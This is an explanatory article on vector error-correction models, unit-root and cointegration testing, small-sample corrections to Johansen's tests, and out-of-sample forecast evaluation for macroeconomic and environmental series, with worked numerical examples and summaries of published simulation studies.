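# Vector error-correction, Bayesian VAR and dynamic factor models for macroeconomic and environmental forecasting, compared with machine learning

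## Trending series, vector autoregressions and forecast tests

Macroeconomic forecasters predict output, prices, interest rates, unemployment and similar quantities, usually for the next few months to the next few years. Their data are monthly, quarterly or annual series that move together, and many have a trend. Forecasters of energy use, carbon dioxide emissions and temperature often work with similar series. Since each series may help predict the others, economists tend to forecast them as a group. Their standard tool since the 1980s has been the vector autoregression (VAR), a set of linear equations in which each variable depends on past values of all the variables.

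A plain VAR has many coefficients, and trends in the data can invalidate the statistics it relies on. Economists have developed three families of linear models in response. Vector error-correction models (VECMs) add long-run relations between trending series. Bayesian VARs (BVARs) pull the coefficients towards simple values the forecaster chooses beforehand. Dynamic factor models (DFMs) condense many series into a few common ones. Machine-learning methods now compete with all three families. These methods range from penalised regressions, random forests and neural networks to pretrained forecasting models, which learn from large collections of other series and then forecast a new one without re-estimation.

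### Stationary series and random walks

A series is stationary if its mean, variance and autocorrelations (its correlations with its own past) do not change over time. The easiest case to work through is the first-order autoregression, or AR(1):

$$y_t = \phi\, y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is an unpredictable shock and $\phi$ is the share of last period's value that carries over. With $\phi = 0.5$, a shock of 1 leaves 0.5 after one period, 0.25 after two and about 0.001 after ten. With $\phi = 0.9$, the shock fades more slowly, and about 0.35 remains after ten periods. With $\phi = 1$, the whole shock is permanent. The series is then a random walk, and economists say it has a unit root.

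The variances also differ. If the shocks have variance 1, the variance of the AR(1) with $\phi = 0.9$ settles at $1/(1-0.81)$, or about 5.3. The variance of a random walk that starts from a fixed point keeps growing, reaching 50 after 50 periods and 100 after 100. The random walk has no mean to return to, so the best forecast of every future value is today's value.

Differencing replaces each value with its change from the previous one. Differencing a random walk recovers its shocks, which are stationary. A series that becomes stationary after one differencing is integrated of order one, written I(1), and one that needs two is I(2). If inflation is I(1), for example, the logarithm of the price level is I(2), because inflation is the change in log prices. Other series fluctuate around a fixed straight line and become stationary once the forecaster subtracts the line. Over thirty or forty years,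 the two kinds of trend can look the same on a chart.

### Spurious regression

Economists in the early 1970s often regressed the level of one trending series on the levels of others and reported a nearly perfect fit. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) tested how reliable such results were. They generated two unrelated random walks of 50 observations, regressed one on the other, and repeated this 100 times. A t-test at the 5 per cent level should find a relationship in about five of the 100 regressions, but it found one in roughly three quarters of them. Analysts usually call a coefficient significant when it is at least about two standard errors from zero. In these regressions the average distance was 4.5 standard errors, and keeping the error rate at 5 per cent would have required a threshold of about 11.

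Adding unrelated random walks as regressors raised the share of tests that wrongly rejected "no relationship" from 76 per cent with one walk to 96 per cent with five. The five walks together appeared to explain 59 per cent of the variance on average. When Granger and Newbold ran the same regressions on changes in the series, false rejections fell to 8 per cent with one regressor and 6 per cent with five.

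The standard error is at fault because its formula assumes that the regression errors are independent of one another. If $y$ is a random walk unrelated to $x$, the regression cannot explain its movements, so the error is a random walk too. Each new observation then nearly repeats the last, and fifty observations hold far less information than the formula assumes. A longer sample does not help. Giles (2015) recounts the 1986 proof by the econometrician Peter Phillips that the t-ratios in such a regression grow without limit as the sample lengthens.

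The same can happen with real data. Granger and Newbold cite a regression of British consumption on spending and the money stock for 1947–1962. Its corrected $R^2$, the share of variance explained after a penalty for the number of regressors, was 0.99 in levels and −0.03 in changes.

### Why unit-root tests disagree

Whether to difference a series depends on whether it has a unit root. The two most common tests for this are the augmented Dickey-Fuller (ADF) test and the KPSS test (Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin). The ADF test regresses the change in a series on its previous level and a few earlier changes. Its null hypothesis is that the series has a unit root, in which case the coefficient on the previous level, $\phi - 1$, is zero. The test rejects the null when the estimate is far enough below zero. The KPSS test instead takes stationarity as its null hypothesis. It treats the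 series as the sum of a random walk and a stationary error, and tests whether the random-walk part has zero variance.

The KPSS test reverses the ADF test's null hypothesis because a test rejects its null only when the evidence against it is strong. *Testing the Null Hypothesis of Stationarity Against the Alternative of Unit Root* pointed out that the usual failure to reject a unit root in economic data might only mean that the data are uninformative. In a short sample, then, the ADF test can easily fail to reject a unit root while the KPSS test fails to reject stationarity for the same series.

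Amano and van Norden (1992), in *Unit-Root Tests and the Burden of Proof*, measured how often this happens. They simulated 10,000 series for each of several processes and lengths, and accepted a result only when the two tests agreed.

| True process | Observations | Both point to a unit root | Both point to stationarity | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary, $\phi = 0.85$ | 50 | 28% | 10% | 62% |
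| Stationary, $\phi = 0.85$ | 100 | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| Stationary, $\phi = 0.85$ | 200 | 5% | 61% | 34% |
| Random walk | 50 | 64% | 3% | 33% |
| Random walk | 200 | 92% | 1% | 7% |

With 50 observations, the ADF test alone failed to detect that the first process was stationary 89 per cent of the time. In nearly all of the 62 per cent of cases that were inconclusive, neither test rejected its null hypothesis.

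The KPSS and ADF tests can also agree on a unit root that does not exist. Caner and Kilian (2000), in *Size Distortions of Tests of the Null Hypothesis of Stationarity*, showed that when a series is stationary but very persistent, the KPSS test wrongly rejects stationarity in up to 77 per cent of trials, instead of the intended 5 per cent. The ADF test rarely rejects a unit root for such a series. Agreement between the two tests is therefore weaker evidence of a unit root than it looks.

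Unit root tests are even less reliable on short annual series. Arltová and Fedorová (2016), in *Selection of Unit Root Test on the Basis of Length*, ran the ADF test on simulated stationary series of 25 observations and found that it failed to reject a unit root in more than half of them once the autoregressive coefficient $\phi$ exceeded 0.3. A forecaster with thirty years of annual emissions data is therefore assuming an order of integration, whatever the test result.

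### The vector autoregression

For $n$ variables and $p$ lags, the VAR is

$$y_t = c + A_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + A_p y_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $y_t$ is now the list of all $n$ variables at time $t$, $c$ is a list of constants, and each $A_i$ is an $n \times n$ table of coefficients. A made-up system with growth $g$, an interest rate $r$ and one lag shows how it produces forecasts:

$$g_t = 1 + 0.5\,g_{t-1} - 0.2\,r_{t-1}, \qquad r_t = 0.5 + 0.1\,g_{t-1} + 0.8\,r_{t-1}$$

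Suppose growth is now 3 per cent and the interest rate is 4 per cent. The equations give 1.7 and 4.0 for next period. To forecast two periods ahead, the forecaster puts those forecasts back into the equations, which gives 1.05 and 3.87, and repeats the step until the forecast reaches the required horizon. This system is stationary, so the forecasts settle at its long-run means of about 0.8 and 2.9. In a VAR with a unit root, at least some of the variables have no long-run mean for their forecasts to settle at.

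In a vector autoregression with $n$ variables and $p$ lags, each equation has $np$ lag coefficients and a constant, so the whole system has $n(np+1)$ coefficients. Three variables with two lags need $3 \times 7 = 21$ coefficients, and twenty monthly variables with twelve lags need $20 \times 241 = 4{,}820$. Forty years of monthly data leave 468 usable observations per equation, because the first twelve months supply only lagged values. That is about two observations for each of the equation's 241 coefficients. With forty variables, each equation has 481 coefficients, more than the number of observations, so least squares has no unique solution.

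Even a small vector autoregression can have too many coefficients for a short annual sample. Thirty years of data on five variables, with three lags, leave 27 usable observations to estimate 16 coefficients per equation. With so few observations, least squares will fit noise as well as regular patterns. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, describe the main remedies as different restrictions on the same system: most coefficients are zero or close to zero, the coefficients lie close to a chosen prior, or a few common factors drive most of the movement.

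### Levels or differences

A forecaster with I(1) series can estimate the VAR in levels or difference the series first. Allen and Fildes (2004), in *Levels, Differences and ECMs*, work through the three-variable, two-lag case, where differencing reduces the number of coefficients from 21 to 12 because it fixes the unit roots instead of estimating them.

Imposing unit roots matters most at long horizons. Suppose a series is a random walk and stands 10 units above its sample mean, so the best forecast at every horizon is 10 units above the mean. If a model in levels estimates $\phi$ at 0.95, its forecast is 9.5 units above the mean for the next period but only 5.4 for twelve periods ahead.

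Differencing also protects against structural breaks, which are lasting changes in how a series behaves. After a permanent shift in level, a stationary model in levels keeps predicting a return to the old mean, whereas a model in differences makes one large error and then starts from the new level. In the published comparisons that Allen and Fildes could find, differences gave more accurate forecasts for 20 series and levels for 7, mostly one step ahead. This evidence comes from only eight studies, so it is suggestive at best.

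Differencing removes any information about where the levels stand relative to one another. Suppose households normally spend 90 per cent of their income and the share has climbed to 95. If they tend to go back to 90, consumption will grow slowly for a while. Differenced data contain the latest growth rates of consumption and income but not this gap. The loss matters when I(1) series are cointegrated, meaning that some combination of them is stationary, so they cannot drift apart without limit. Chen and Wang note that a VAR in differences then generally leaves out the term that restores the relation, and that a neural network may also miss it if its inputs discard the levels. They add that a model in differences may still forecast short-run movements well.

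The harm done by a wrong choice depends on how close the series is to a unit root. In the simulations that Allen and Fildes review, treating a stationary system as if it had unit roots did little harm when its largest roots were 0.99. It did matter at 0.95, and for clearly stationary systems it worsened forecasts at every horizon. The tests are weakest very near 1, where this mistake matters least. But with $\phi = 0.85$ and fifty observations, the tests are still usually inconclusive, and the mistake does more harm.

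### Scoring forecasts

A model with enough coefficients can fit the past almost perfectly and still forecast badly. Forecasters therefore rely on out-of-sample tests, which score forecasts of observations that were not used to fit or select the model. With an expanding window, the forecaster fits the model to the early part of the data, forecasts the next few periods, adds the new observations, refits the model, and repeats this to the end of the sample. With a rolling window, the forecaster also drops the oldest observations when adding new ones.

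Chen and Wang followed this routine in their own comparison, using monthly US inflation, industrial production growth and the federal funds rate (the central bank's policy rate) from 1960 to 2024. They first fitted each model to data through 2014, chose its settings by its forecasts for 2015–2019, and scored it only on 2020–2024, refitting once a year on all the data to date. The five test years gave them 60 forecasts at one month ahead but only 49 at twelve months.

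Researchers usually score forecasts by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared forecast error. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so a single pandemic month can dominate a five-year test. Because an RMSE is in the units of its series, researchers tend to report an RMSE ratio, the model's RMSE divided by a benchmark's. A ratio below one means the model was more accurate. Chen and Wang's penalised regression had an average ratio of 0.795 across its variables and horizons, so its RMSE was on average about a fifth smaller than the benchmark's. For 2021–2024 alone, the average ratio was 0.821.

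A ratio is hard to interpret without knowing the benchmark, because a model can easily beat one benchmark and lose to another. Chen and Wang used the naive, or no-change, forecast, which repeats the latest value at every horizon. This forecast is hard to beat for the many economic series that are close to random walks, and Granger and Newbold described it as often adequate, though not optimal. The other common benchmark is an AR(1) with a constant, whose forecasts decay towards the mean. If the mean is 2, the latest value is 4 and $\phi$ is 0.8, it predicts 3.6 and then 3.28, while the no-change forecast stays at 4. A no-change forecast for the level of output implies zero growth, whereas a no-change forecast for growth repeats last quarter's growth rate.

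Data revisions complicate the test further. Statistical offices revise output figures for years after first publishing them, and a data vintage is the data as published on a given date. A real-time test gives each model only the vintage available on the forecast date. Chen and Wang used tables retrieved in November 2026, so their models used revised figures that were not yet available on the forecast dates. They call their exercise "pseudo-out-of-sample" for this reason.

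### The Diebold-Mariano test

One forecast always has the lower error in a given sample, if only by luck. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test for this in 1995. For each date, take the squared error of the first forecast minus that of the second and call the difference $d_t$. If the two are equally accurate, $d_t$ averages zero in the long run, so the test divides its sample mean by the standard error of that mean:

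$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\widehat{\mathrm{se}}(\bar d)}$$

In large samples, a test statistic beyond about ±1.96 rejects equal accuracy at the 5 per cent level. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, gives the example of two inflation forecasts, one from a survey and one from bond prices, with mean squared errors of 1.80 and 1.92, a difference of −0.12. If the standard error of this difference were 0.05, the statistic would be −2.4 and the survey forecast would be significantly more accurate. With a standard error of 0.10, the statistic would be −1.2, and chance could reasonably explain the difference.

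Forecasts several steps ahead share some of the same shocks, so their errors are correlated over time, and the standard error has to allow for this correlation. Small test sets need a further correction, which the software company Aptech describes in its manual. The correction reduces the test statistic by about 18 per cent for twenty forecasts made four steps ahead.

The test assumes that $d_t$ is stationary, which Diebold regards as a tolerable approximation in many cases and one that the analyst can check. He designed the test to compare forecasts and objects that many researchers use it to choose between models. He argues that holding back part of the sample to choose a model wastes data, and that criteria that use the full sample do better. He accepts out-of-sample comparison as a way to learn how well rival methods predicted in a particular historical period.

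An average over the whole test period can also hide temporary differences in accuracy. *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy* (Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga, 2026) presents a version of the test built from averages over short moving windows. The short windows also keep errors in estimated coefficients from distorting the result, even when the model behind a forecast is unknown. The paper applies the test to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running panel of US forecasters. The panel's forecasts beat autoregressive and no-change benchmarks mainly in recessions, and were about as accurate as the benchmarks in calmer times.

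## How a vector error-correction model works

A vector error-correction model (VECM) forecasts changes, as a VAR in differences does, but it also uses the latest gap between the levels of the series, such as the gap between consumption and income, to predict them. This is valid only if the gap is stationary, meaning the series are cointegrated.

### Cointegration

Castle and Hendry recount in *Clive W.J. Granger and Cointegration* that Granger found the idea of cointegration while trying to refute Hendry's criticism of Granger and Newbold's work on spurious regressions. Engle and Granger (1987) formally defined it in *Co-Integration and Error Correction* and called the weights in the stationary combination the cointegrating vector. For log consumption and log income, the weights might be 1 and −1, which makes the weighted sum the log of the share of income that households spend.

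A weighted sum of I(1) series is usually I(1) as well. The series are cointegrated only in the special case where some set of weights exactly cancels their permanent movements, so that the weighted sum, or gap, keeps crossing its mean. Without such weights, every gap between the series can drift for decades, and a long-run relation is of no practical use. In their examples, Engle and Granger found that consumption and income were cointegrated, as were short and long interest rates, but wages and prices were not.

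Three or more series can have more than one long-run relation. The number of independent relations is the cointegrating rank, $r$. If all $n$ series are I(1), the rank can be at most $n-1$. With $n$ independent stationary combinations, each series could be written as a linear combination of them, so it would be stationary too.

### From a VAR in levels to a VECM

The VECM is a rearranged VAR. With two lags, the VAR in levels is

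$$y_t = c + A_1 y_{t-1} + A_2 y_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t$$

Subtract $y_{t-1}$ from both sides, then add and subtract $A_2 y_{t-1}$ on the right. With $I$ for the identity matrix and $\Delta$ for a change from the previous period, the result is

$$\Delta y_t = c + (A_1 + A_2 - I)\,y_{t-1} - A_2\,\Delta y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

This is still the same model, with the same errors. For $p$ lags, the same steps give

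$$\Delta y_t = c + \Pi y_{t-1} + \Gamma_1 \Delta y_{t-1} + \dots + \Gamma_{p-1}\Delta y_{t-p+1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \Pi = A_1 + \dots + A_p - I$$

Now suppose that all the series are I(1). The changes and the errors are stationary, so the remaining term, $\Pi y_{t-1}$, has to be stationary too. Each row of $\Pi$ is a set of weights on the levels, and must therefore be either a row of zeros or a cointegrating vector. If there are $r$ independent relations, every row is some mixture of those $r$ vectors, and $\Pi$ splits into two smaller tables of coefficients:

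$$\Pi = \alpha\beta'$$

The matrix $\beta$ has $n$ rows and $r$ columns, one for each long-run relation, so $\beta' y_{t-1}$ contains last period's gaps. The matrix $\alpha$ has the same shape, and its entries are the adjustment speeds, which measure how strongly each series responds to each gap.

If the rank is zero, $\Pi$ is zero and the model is a VAR in differences. If the rank is $n$, all the series are stationary and the VAR in levels needs no restriction. If the rank is between zero and $n$, the model is a VECM. A rank of one does not always mean that two series move together, because a single stationary variable also adds one to the rank. A weight of one on that variable and zero on the rest gives a stationary combination.

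The restriction reduces the number of coefficients only modestly. An unrestricted $\Pi$ has $n^2$ coefficients, while $\alpha\beta'$ has $2nr - r^2$ free ones. A model of four series with three lags has 52 coefficients in levels, 43 as a VECM with one long-run relation, and 36 in differences. Most of the VECM's coefficients are on the lagged changes, so a VECM with many series overfits for much the same reason as a plain VAR.

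### Granger's representation theorem

Engle and Granger prove a theorem, first stated by Granger in 1983, that cointegrated series always have an error-correction form and that I(1) series generated by an error-correction model are always cointegrated. At least one of the series must therefore respond to the gap, because otherwise nothing would bring the series back together and the gap would not be stationary. The theorem also implies that a VAR in levels contains the right terms for cointegrated series but ignores the restriction on $\Pi$.

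A later form of the theorem splits the series into a starting value, a stochastic trend and a stationary part. *Common Trends and Long-Run Identification in Nonlinear Structural VARs* (2024) sets out this form and then extends it. With $n$ series and $r$ cointegrating relations, $n - r$ independent random walks drive the stochastic trend, so two cointegrated series share one random walk.

A small example shows both forms at work. Take two series with $\beta = (1, -1)$, so that the gap is the first minus the second, and $\alpha = (-0.2, 0.1)$, with no constant and no lagged changes:

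$$\Delta y_{1,t} = -0.2\,(y_{1,t-1} - y_{2,t-1}) + \varepsilon_{1,t}, \qquad \Delta y_{2,t} = 0.1\,(y_{1,t-1} - y_{2,t-1}) + \varepsilon_{2,t}$$

If the first series is at 110 and the second is at 100, the gap is 10. In the next period, the first should fall by 2, or 20 per cent of the gap, and the second should rise by 1, or 10 per cent, leaving a gap of 7. The gap shrinks by 30 per cent each period.

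| Periods ahead | First series | Second series | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110.00 | 100.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 108.00 | 101.00 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 106.60 | 101.70 | 4.90 |
| 5 | 104.45 | 102.77 | 1.68 |
| 10 | 103.52 | 103.24 | 0.28 |
| Long run | 103.33 | 103.33 | 0.00 |

A model in differences that treats the two series as driftless random walks would forecast 110 and 100 at every horizon.

The meeting point depends on the adjustment speeds. The first series falls by twice as much as the second rises, so the sum $y_1 + 2y_2$ stays at 310 unless there is a new shock, and both series settle at a third of that, 103.33. This sum is the common random walk. A shock of 1 to the first series eventually raises both series by a third, and a shock of 1 to the second raises both by two thirds. If only the first series adjusted, with $\alpha = (-0.2, 0)$, both would settle at 100.

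### The Engle-Granger two-step method

The forecaster has to estimate $\beta$, $\alpha$ and the rank. In the simplest method, the forecaster first regresses the level of one series on the level of the other by least squares. The slope estimates the long-run relation, and the residuals estimate the gaps. The forecaster then regresses the change in each series on last period's residual and on lagged changes. The coefficient on the residual estimates the adjustment speed.

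The first step is the kind of regression that Granger and Newbold warned against, and its standard errors are still misleading, but the slope is reliable in long samples if the series are cointegrated. Any wrong slope leaves part of the random walk in the residuals, so their variance grows with the sample. Because least squares minimises the squared residuals, its estimate then falls close to the true slope. Doubling the sample roughly halves the typical error in the slope, compared with a cut of about 30 per cent in an ordinary regression. Engle and Granger show that in large samples the second step is as accurate as it would be if the forecaster knew the true relation. They also mention simulations by the econometrician James Stock in which the bias of the slope could be important in small samples.

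To check for cointegration, the forecaster tests the residuals for a unit root, using a test such as the augmented Dickey-Fuller. The usual critical values are too lenient because least squares picks the slope that makes the residuals vary least, so they tend to look stationary even when the series are unrelated. With stricter critical values, the test often misses cointegration when adjustment is slow. Engle and Granger simulated a simple two-variable system in which 80 per cent of the gap carried over to the next period, and the best of their seven tests detected cointegration 66 per cent of the time. The detection rate fell to 20 per cent when 90 per cent of the gap carried over.

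The method also requires choosing which series to put on the left of the regression, and in a short sample this choice can change the result. With more than two series there are more possible regressions, and a single regression can estimate only one relation.

### Johansen's reduced-rank regression

The econometrician Søren Johansen's method estimates all the relations together and does not single out one series. It starts from the VECM with normally distributed errors and finds the coefficients that make the data most likely, for a given rank:

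1. Regress the current changes on the lagged changes and a constant, and keep the residuals.
2. Do the same with last period's levels.
3. Find the weighted sum of the level residuals and the weighted sum of the change residuals that have the highest possible correlation with each other. Call the squared correlation $\lambda_1$.
4. Find the next most correlated pair that is unrelated to the pair already found, and continue until there are $n$ squared correlations, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_n$.

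A stationary combination of the levels helps predict the changes because the series respond to it, so its squared correlation with the changes stays above zero however long the sample. A combination that is a random walk cannot predict stationary changes in this way, and its squared correlation goes to zero as the sample grows. The weights on the levels for the $r$ largest correlations estimate $\beta$, and regressing the changes on the resulting gaps then gives $\alpha$.

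The same correlations supply two tests of the rank:

$$\text{trace} = -T\sum_{i=r+1}^{n}\ln(1-\lambda_i), \qquad \text{maximum eigenvalue} = -T\ln(1-\lambda_{r+1})$$

where $T$ is the number of observations. The trace test compares a rank of $r$ with any higher rank, and the maximum-eigenvalue test compares it with $r+1$. The forecaster starts at $r = 0$, raises $r$ by one after each rejection, and stops at the first rank that the test does not reject.

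*vec intro*, an entry in the manual for the statistical software Stata, fits the model to monthly house prices in Dallas and Houston from 1990 to 2003. The squared correlations are 0.245 and 0.001. With 166 usable observations, the trace statistic for rank zero is 46.8, far above the 5 per cent critical value of 15.4. For rank one it is 0.18, below the critical value of 3.76, so the procedure stops at one long-run relation. The estimated adjustment coefficient for Dallas is −0.30, which means that when Dallas prices were 1 per cent above the long-run relation, they tended to fall by about 0.3 per cent over the next month, other things equal.

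Adding Austin and San Antonio gives two cointegrating relations. The data do not determine each one separately, because any mixture of two stationary combinations is also stationary. An economist who wants to interpret one relation, say as a link between Dallas and Houston alone, has to impose further restrictions. Forecasting does not require them, because the forecasts depend only on the product $\alpha\beta'$, which is the same for every mixture.

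### Lags, constants and trends

The forecaster has to choose the number of lags before testing the rank. Too few lags leave the errors autocorrelated, so the tests are no longer justified, but a short sample may not have enough data to estimate the coefficients on many lags reliably. Standard selection rules often disagree. For the four Texan cities, a likelihood-ratio test selects three lags, the Hannan-Quinn criterion two and the Schwarz criterion one.

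The treatment of constants and trends matters as well. A constant outside the long-run relation gives the series a drift, which the forecasts continue indefinitely. A constant inside the relation sets only the normal size of the gap, such as households spending 90 per cent of their income. Stata offers the five combinations that Johansen proposed:

| Specification | Trend in the levels | Long-run relation is stationary around |
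|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted trend | Quadratic | A straight line |
| Restricted trend | Linear | A straight line |
| Unrestricted constant | Linear | A constant |
| Restricted constant | None | A constant |
| No constant or trend | None | Zero |

Each specification has its own critical values, so the forecaster needs to choose one before testing. It is rarely sensible to extrapolate a quadratic trend. For most macroeconomic series, the forecaster in practice decides whether the series drift and whether the gap between them also drifts.

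### False relations in short samples

The usual critical values for Johansen's tests come from theory for very long samples, so in short samples the tests find relations that do not exist. *Cointegration in large VARs* (Bykhovskaya and Gorin, 2020) compares several versions of the tests on unrelated random walks with 30 observations each. Its figures for Johansen's trace test and the simple correction to it come from earlier simulations by Gonzalo and Pitarakis. The table gives the share of samples in which each test, run at the 5 per cent level, found a false relation.

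| Number of series | Standard trace test | With simple correction | Bykhovskaya and Gorin's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.8% | 3.6% | 6.6% |
| 6 | 31.7% | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 67.4% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 96.7% | 1.0% | 2.6% |

With few observations, some combination of the levels will always correlate by chance with some combination of the changes, and more series give more combinations to choose from. Bykhovskaya and Gorin point out that with fewer than two observations per series, the largest correlation in their version of the test is exactly one, whatever the data. A much longer sample helps only gradually. With ten series, the standard test performs poorly at 100 observations, according to *Largevars* (Bykhovskaya, Gorin and Kiss, 2025).

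Extra lags do similar damage. Johansen (2002), in *A Small Sample Correction for the Test of Cointegrating Rank*, simulated five unrelated random walks and fitted models with one to four lags, although one was enough. These are the shares of samples in which the trace test found a false relation, before and after his correction:

| Lags | 50 observations, standard | 50 observations, corrected | 100 observations, standard | 100 observations, corrected |
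|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5% | 9.2% | 9.4% | 8.2% |
| 2 | 37.1% | 11.0% | 16.9% | 7.9% |
| 3 | 69.1% | 18.1% | 27.8% | 9.4% |
| 4 | 92.7% | 31.7% | 43.8% | 11.7% |

The simplest of the three main corrections, from Reinsel and Ahn, multiplies the test statistic by $(T - pn)/T$, where $p$ is the number of lags. With one lag, five series and 30 observations, this shrinks the statistic by a sixth. The correction doesn't depend on how the particular series behave, and with ten series it shrinks the statistic so much that the test will probably miss many real relations.

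Johansen's correction divides the statistic by an estimate of the ratio of its average in a sample of this size to its average in a very long sample. The estimate depends on the fitted coefficients as well as the number of series, lags and observations. He found that the correction works reasonably well when the number of lags times the number of series is less than a fifth of the number of observations. By this rule, thirty years of annual data are enough for five series with one lag, but only two series with two lags.

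The third method is the bootstrap. The forecaster fits the model with the rank under test imposed, generates many artificial samples from it by reshuffling the residuals, and computes the trace statistic in each. The real statistic counts as large only if it exceeds about 95 per cent of the artificial ones. Cavaliere, Taylor and Trenkler (2010), in *Bootstrap Co-integration Rank Testing*, tried this on samples of three series with two lags, 50 observations and no cointegration. The standard trace test found a false relation in 23.6 per cent of samples, while four bootstrap versions did so in 5.4 to 6.2 per cent.

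All three corrections make real relations harder to find. Johansen measured this effect in simulations based on a model of Danish money, income and two interest rates with 53 quarterly observations. His correction reduced false findings of a long-run relation from 19.2 to 6.4 per cent of samples without one, but it also reduced correct findings from 90.8 to 76.9 per cent of samples with one. The correction still looks worthwhile, since a test that finds a relation in a fifth of unrelated samples is not very informative. In the real Danish data, the trace statistic was 49.1, below both the usual critical value of 53.4 and the more accurate value of 61.9 estimated by simulation. Johansen concluded that there was very little evidence of cointegration, although he had earlier used the same data in a textbook to illustrate a model with one relation.

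For large systems, Bykhovskaya and Gorin derived new critical values from theory in which the number of series grows with the number of observations. Their test uses only the few largest correlations. It had high power with about 30 series and at least 150 observations, so it suits weekly financial data better than annual emissions data.

Pooling countries may help more when the data are annual. Chudik, Pesaran and Smith (2025), in *Analysis of Multiple Long Run Relations in Panel Data Models*, estimate the number of long-run relations from many countries or firms together. In their simulations, the method almost always found the right number with only 20 periods and 50 units. Running Johansen's trace test on each unit and averaging the results did worse. The method assumes that the long-run relations are the same in every country, which is a strong assumption for, say, energy use and income.

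A forecaster with 30 to 60 observations can therefore put little weight on a rank test that is not corrected for small samples. Economic theory or longer data series from other countries may be better evidence for a long-run relation, and a Bayesian prior can favour such a relation without imposing it.

### When the assumptions fail

The derivation of the VECM assumed that no series is I(2). If one is, its changes still have a unit root, and the argument that $\Pi y_{t-1}$ must be stationary no longer holds. Price levels are the series most often suspected of being I(2). The rank tests are unreliable even when a series is only close to I(2). Johansen simulated five series with 50 observations and no cointegration, and varied how persistent their changes were. The trace test found a false relation in 38 per cent of samples when the changes were unpredictable, and in 98 per cent when they had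 an autoregressive coefficient of 0.9. With 100 observations, the figures were 17 and 94 per cent. His correction to the test went too far in the most persistent case, and the corrected test almost never found a relation. He advises testing for I(2) series before testing the rank. Forecasters often avoid the problem by using inflation instead of the price level, or by dividing nominal series by prices.

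The VECM also assumes that the long-run relation and the adjustment speeds stay the same. Suppose that in the example above a tax reform permanently raises the normal gap from 0 to 10. Series at 110 and 100 are now in equilibrium, but the old model still predicts that the first will fall by 2 and the second will rise by 1. This error recurs every period until someone re-estimates the model. How much such errors reduce accuracy, and how often cointegration improves forecasts despite them, depend on the horizon and the benchmark.

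Some tests allow for changes of this kind. *Can Renewable Energy Mitigate Inflationary Pressures from Energy Imports* (2026), a study of Turkey, supplements Johansen's test with one by Hatemi-J that allows for up to two breaks in the long-run relation at unknown dates. Harris, Leybourne and Taylor (2016), in *Tests of the co-integration rank in VAR models*, allow for a possible break in the trend of the series. Newer methods need more data. The tests in *Cointegration by Parts* (2026) are for cointegration that holds in only part of the sample. They are accurate with 350 observations, but with 90 they find false relations up to 12.6 per cent of the time at the 5 per cent level. *Testing for Smooth Structural Change in Cointegrated Systems* (2026) covers gradual changes in $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the smallest sample in its simulations has 400 observations.

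Cavaliere, Rahbek and Taylor showed that Johansen's tests become unreliable when the error variance changes over time, even if the coefficients are constant. They recommend a version of the bootstrap that preserves the pattern of large and small errors.

Finally, the standard VECM is linear, so a gap twice as large produces twice the correction. This is implausible where adjustment has a fixed cost. For example, traders will not ship a commodity between two markets when the price difference is smaller than the freight charge. In a threshold error-correction model, the adjustment speed depends on whether the gap is above or below some limit. If the series in the example adjusted only when the gap exceeded 5, then without new shocks the gap would shrink from 10 to 7 to 4.9 and stay there, leaving the series at 106.6 and 101.7 instead of 103.33. A linear VECM fitted to such data would estimate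 an average speed, too slow for large gaps and too fast for small ones.

The long-run relation can itself be nonlinear. *Cointegration with Occasionally Binding Constraints* (2022) extends Granger's theorem to systems in which a variable hits a limit, as short-term interest rates do near zero. In simulations of such systems, *Inference on Common Trends in a Cointegrated Nonlinear SVAR* (2025) found that Breitung's established rank test tends to count too many random walks, and therefore too few long-run relations, when cointegration is nonlinear. The paper proposes a modified test that avoids this error.

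Chen and Wang note that estimating a threshold model requires enough observations on each side of the threshold. Thirty years of annual data might include only five or six years with a large gap, too few to estimate a separate adjustment speed with any confidence.

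## When imposing cointegration improves a forecast

A long-run relation should help most with forecasts far ahead, since it limits how far the series can drift apart. Engle and Yoo made this case in 1987, showing that a VECM's forecasts satisfy the long-run relation exactly once the horizon is long enough, and that the error in forecasting the gap stays bounded while the error for each series keeps growing. According to Allen and Fildes's summary, Engle and Yoo's simulations of a two-variable cointegrated system found that the VECM forecast better than a VAR in levels at long horizons, but not at horizons of up to six periods.

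Christoffersen and Diebold (1997) argued in *Cointegration and Long-Horizon Forecasting* that, by the usual measure of accuracy, imposing cointegration improves forecasts at short and moderate horizons rather than long ones. This contradicted the accepted view that it helps mainly at long horizons.

### Why the advantage fades

The adjustment that a VECM makes for today's gap is limited. In the previous section's example, a gap of 10 lowers the forecast of the first series by at most 6.67, which is the long-run effect. But uncertainty about the common random walk grows with every period. At long horizons it is much larger than the adjustment, and the ratio of the two models' mean squared errors approaches one.

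Christoffersen and Diebold work through a case in which $x$ is a random walk and $y$ equals $x$ plus independent noise. The VECM forecasts both series at the latest value of $x$. When each series has its own model instead, the model for $y$ estimates the trend from past values of $y$ alone. If the shocks and the noise both have variance 1, the expected squared errors for the two series sum to $2h+1$ for the VECM at horizon $h$, and to about $2h+1.62$ for the separate models. The separate models' total error is therefore 21 per cent higher one period ahead (3.62 against 3), but only 0.6 per cent higher fifty periods ahead (101.62 against 101).

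The separate models do well because they have the right number of unit roots. Engle and Yoo had compared the VECM with a VAR in levels, whose unit roots have to be estimated and tend to come out slightly below one. Christoffersen and Diebold simulated 4,000 samples of 100 observations and found that the VAR in levels fell further behind the VECM as the horizon grew, while a VAR in differences matched the VECM at long horizons. They concluded that the benefit Engle and Yoo had attributed to cointegration came from imposing unit roots. This fits earlier simulations by other researchers of four-variable systems with two unit roots, in which imposing a third unit root did no harm at any horizon and imposing all four did no harm at long horizons.

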